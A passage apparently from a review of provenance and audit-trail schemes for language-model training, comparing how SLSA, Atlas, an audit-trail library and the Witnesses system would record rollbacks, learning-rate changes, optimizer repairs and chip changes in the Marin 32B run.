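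One of their invented cases shows where such records matter most. A hospital group uses a language model to draft summaries of patients' visits, and its safety office later finds that follow-up care was delayed in a cluster of cases. Investigators need to know which version each clinic was using, when someone changed the templates, and who approved the expansion beyond the first small group of doctors, none of which they could learn by replaying the model's training.

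Every event has the same basic fields: an identifier, a time, the system and person involved, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, free-form details, and the hashes that link it to neighbouring events. A signature is optional. An industry or regulator can require further fields.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that this is practical. A few lines of code connect it to Hugging Face's training software, and it logs the start and end of fine-tuning, each pass through the data, evaluations and saved checkpoints. Managers can enter approvals, waivers and attestations from a command line. The paper calls the overhead modest but reports no measurements.

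The library's integrity check can't on its own detect entries deleted from the end of the log, though Ojewale and colleagues say it can confirm that nobody has shortened the log. An auditor runs the check by recomputing the chain of hashes. If someone deletes the last 20 of 500 entries, the remaining 480 still form a valid chain. To notice the deletion, the auditor needs a copy of the 500th entry's hash from outside the file. Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring the log to an outside timestamping service, but the prototype doesn't do so.

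As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, the approach is also limited because a log can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another. If a better model follows an approval, the log doesn't prove that the approved change caused the improvement, or even that anyone made the change as described.

### Testing the schemes on four events

The table tests each scheme against four events. Marin 32B went through three of them: a rollback, repairs to its optimizer state and a move between chip types. The fourth is a live change to the learning rate, as in the earlier invented run. "Shows" means the scheme's rules or software would record the event. "Could show" means an existing field has room for the event, but nothing ensures that the trainer enters it.

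| Event | SLSA | Tan and colleagues | Spoczynski and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues | Liu and Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback with skipped batches | Could show | Misses | Could show the rollback, misses the batches | Could show | Shows, but as a failure |
| Live learning-rate change | Shows at Level 3 | Could show, as a hash | Shows if made through the pipeline | Could show | Shows, but as a failure |
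| Rebuilt optimizer state | Could show | Misses | Could show | Could show | Shows, but as a failure |
| Move to another chip type | Could show | Could show, as a hash | Misses | Could show | Misses in the step entries |

SLSA can record a rollback if the trainer describes each stretch between restarts as a separate build. The rollback then appears as a build that starts from an older checkpoint, and the external parameters can list the skipped batches. If the trainer describes the whole run as one build, the record may not show an automatic rollback. Atlas could link the new stretch to the old checkpoint, but it hashes datasets without recording the order of batches. Tan and colleagues' claims contain a checksum of the training log, so a verifier would learn of the rollback only by obtaining a log that records it.

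The transcript contains hashes of every batch used, so a verifier who knows the planned order can find any missing batches. But the state after a rollback doesn't match the end of the previous step, and Witnesses counts an abandoned attempt as a failure.

SLSA Level 3 would cover a learning rate changed remotely during a run, because the platform must record every remote interaction that influences a build as an external parameter. The format has no field for the training step, so the trainer would have to include the step in that parameter. Atlas's prototype monitors Kubeflow for changed parameters, but would probably miss a value that an engineer typed directly into the training program.

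The audit-trail library logs the learning rate with events such as the end of a pass through the data, which might occur only once in a large run. The logged rate may also be the configured value rather than the one in use. An approval entry could at least show who agreed to a change to the rate and why.

Witnesses records every step but replays only a random sample, checking each against a single declared update function. That function can include a planned schedule. An unplanned change, however, alters either the function or the state between steps, so it looks the same as tampering. A trainer who expected such changes could probably pass the learning rate into the program with each batch.

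A trainer using SLSA could record a manual repair to the optimizer state as a separate build, with the last good checkpoint as a dependency. If an engineer made the repair on a personal workstation, that build couldn't exceed Level 1. A note such as "state edited by hand" belongs in the external parameters, where verifiers should reject anything unexpected, rather than in one of the extra fields SLSA lets trainers add. Software ignores added fields it doesn't recognise, and SLSA advises that ignoring one should never turn a rejection into an acceptance.

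Atlas compares each file entering a pipeline with a list of known good hashes, so it could expose a rebuilt state that someone brought in from outside. This works only if the hash covers the optimizer state as well as the weights. The audit trail can include a description of the repair and the name of whoever authorised it, but a description alone wouldn't let a verifier repeat the repair.

**Chip type.** Tan and colleagues have the most specific field for chip type, but it has one entry for the whole run, so a verifier wouldn't know when the run moved to a different chip. SLSA requires a platform identifier, but requires a new one only if the platform's security changes, so two types of chip with different rounding could share an identifier. Atlas's signed measurement covers the host processor, so it wouldn't show a change of accelerator.

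The step entries in Witnesses don't include the chip type, although a record at the start of the transcript could. The system's own checks don't need it, because the system replays each sampled step on the hardware training the model. But someone who later wanted to replay part of the run from a saved checkpoint wouldn't know from these entries alone which type of chip to use.
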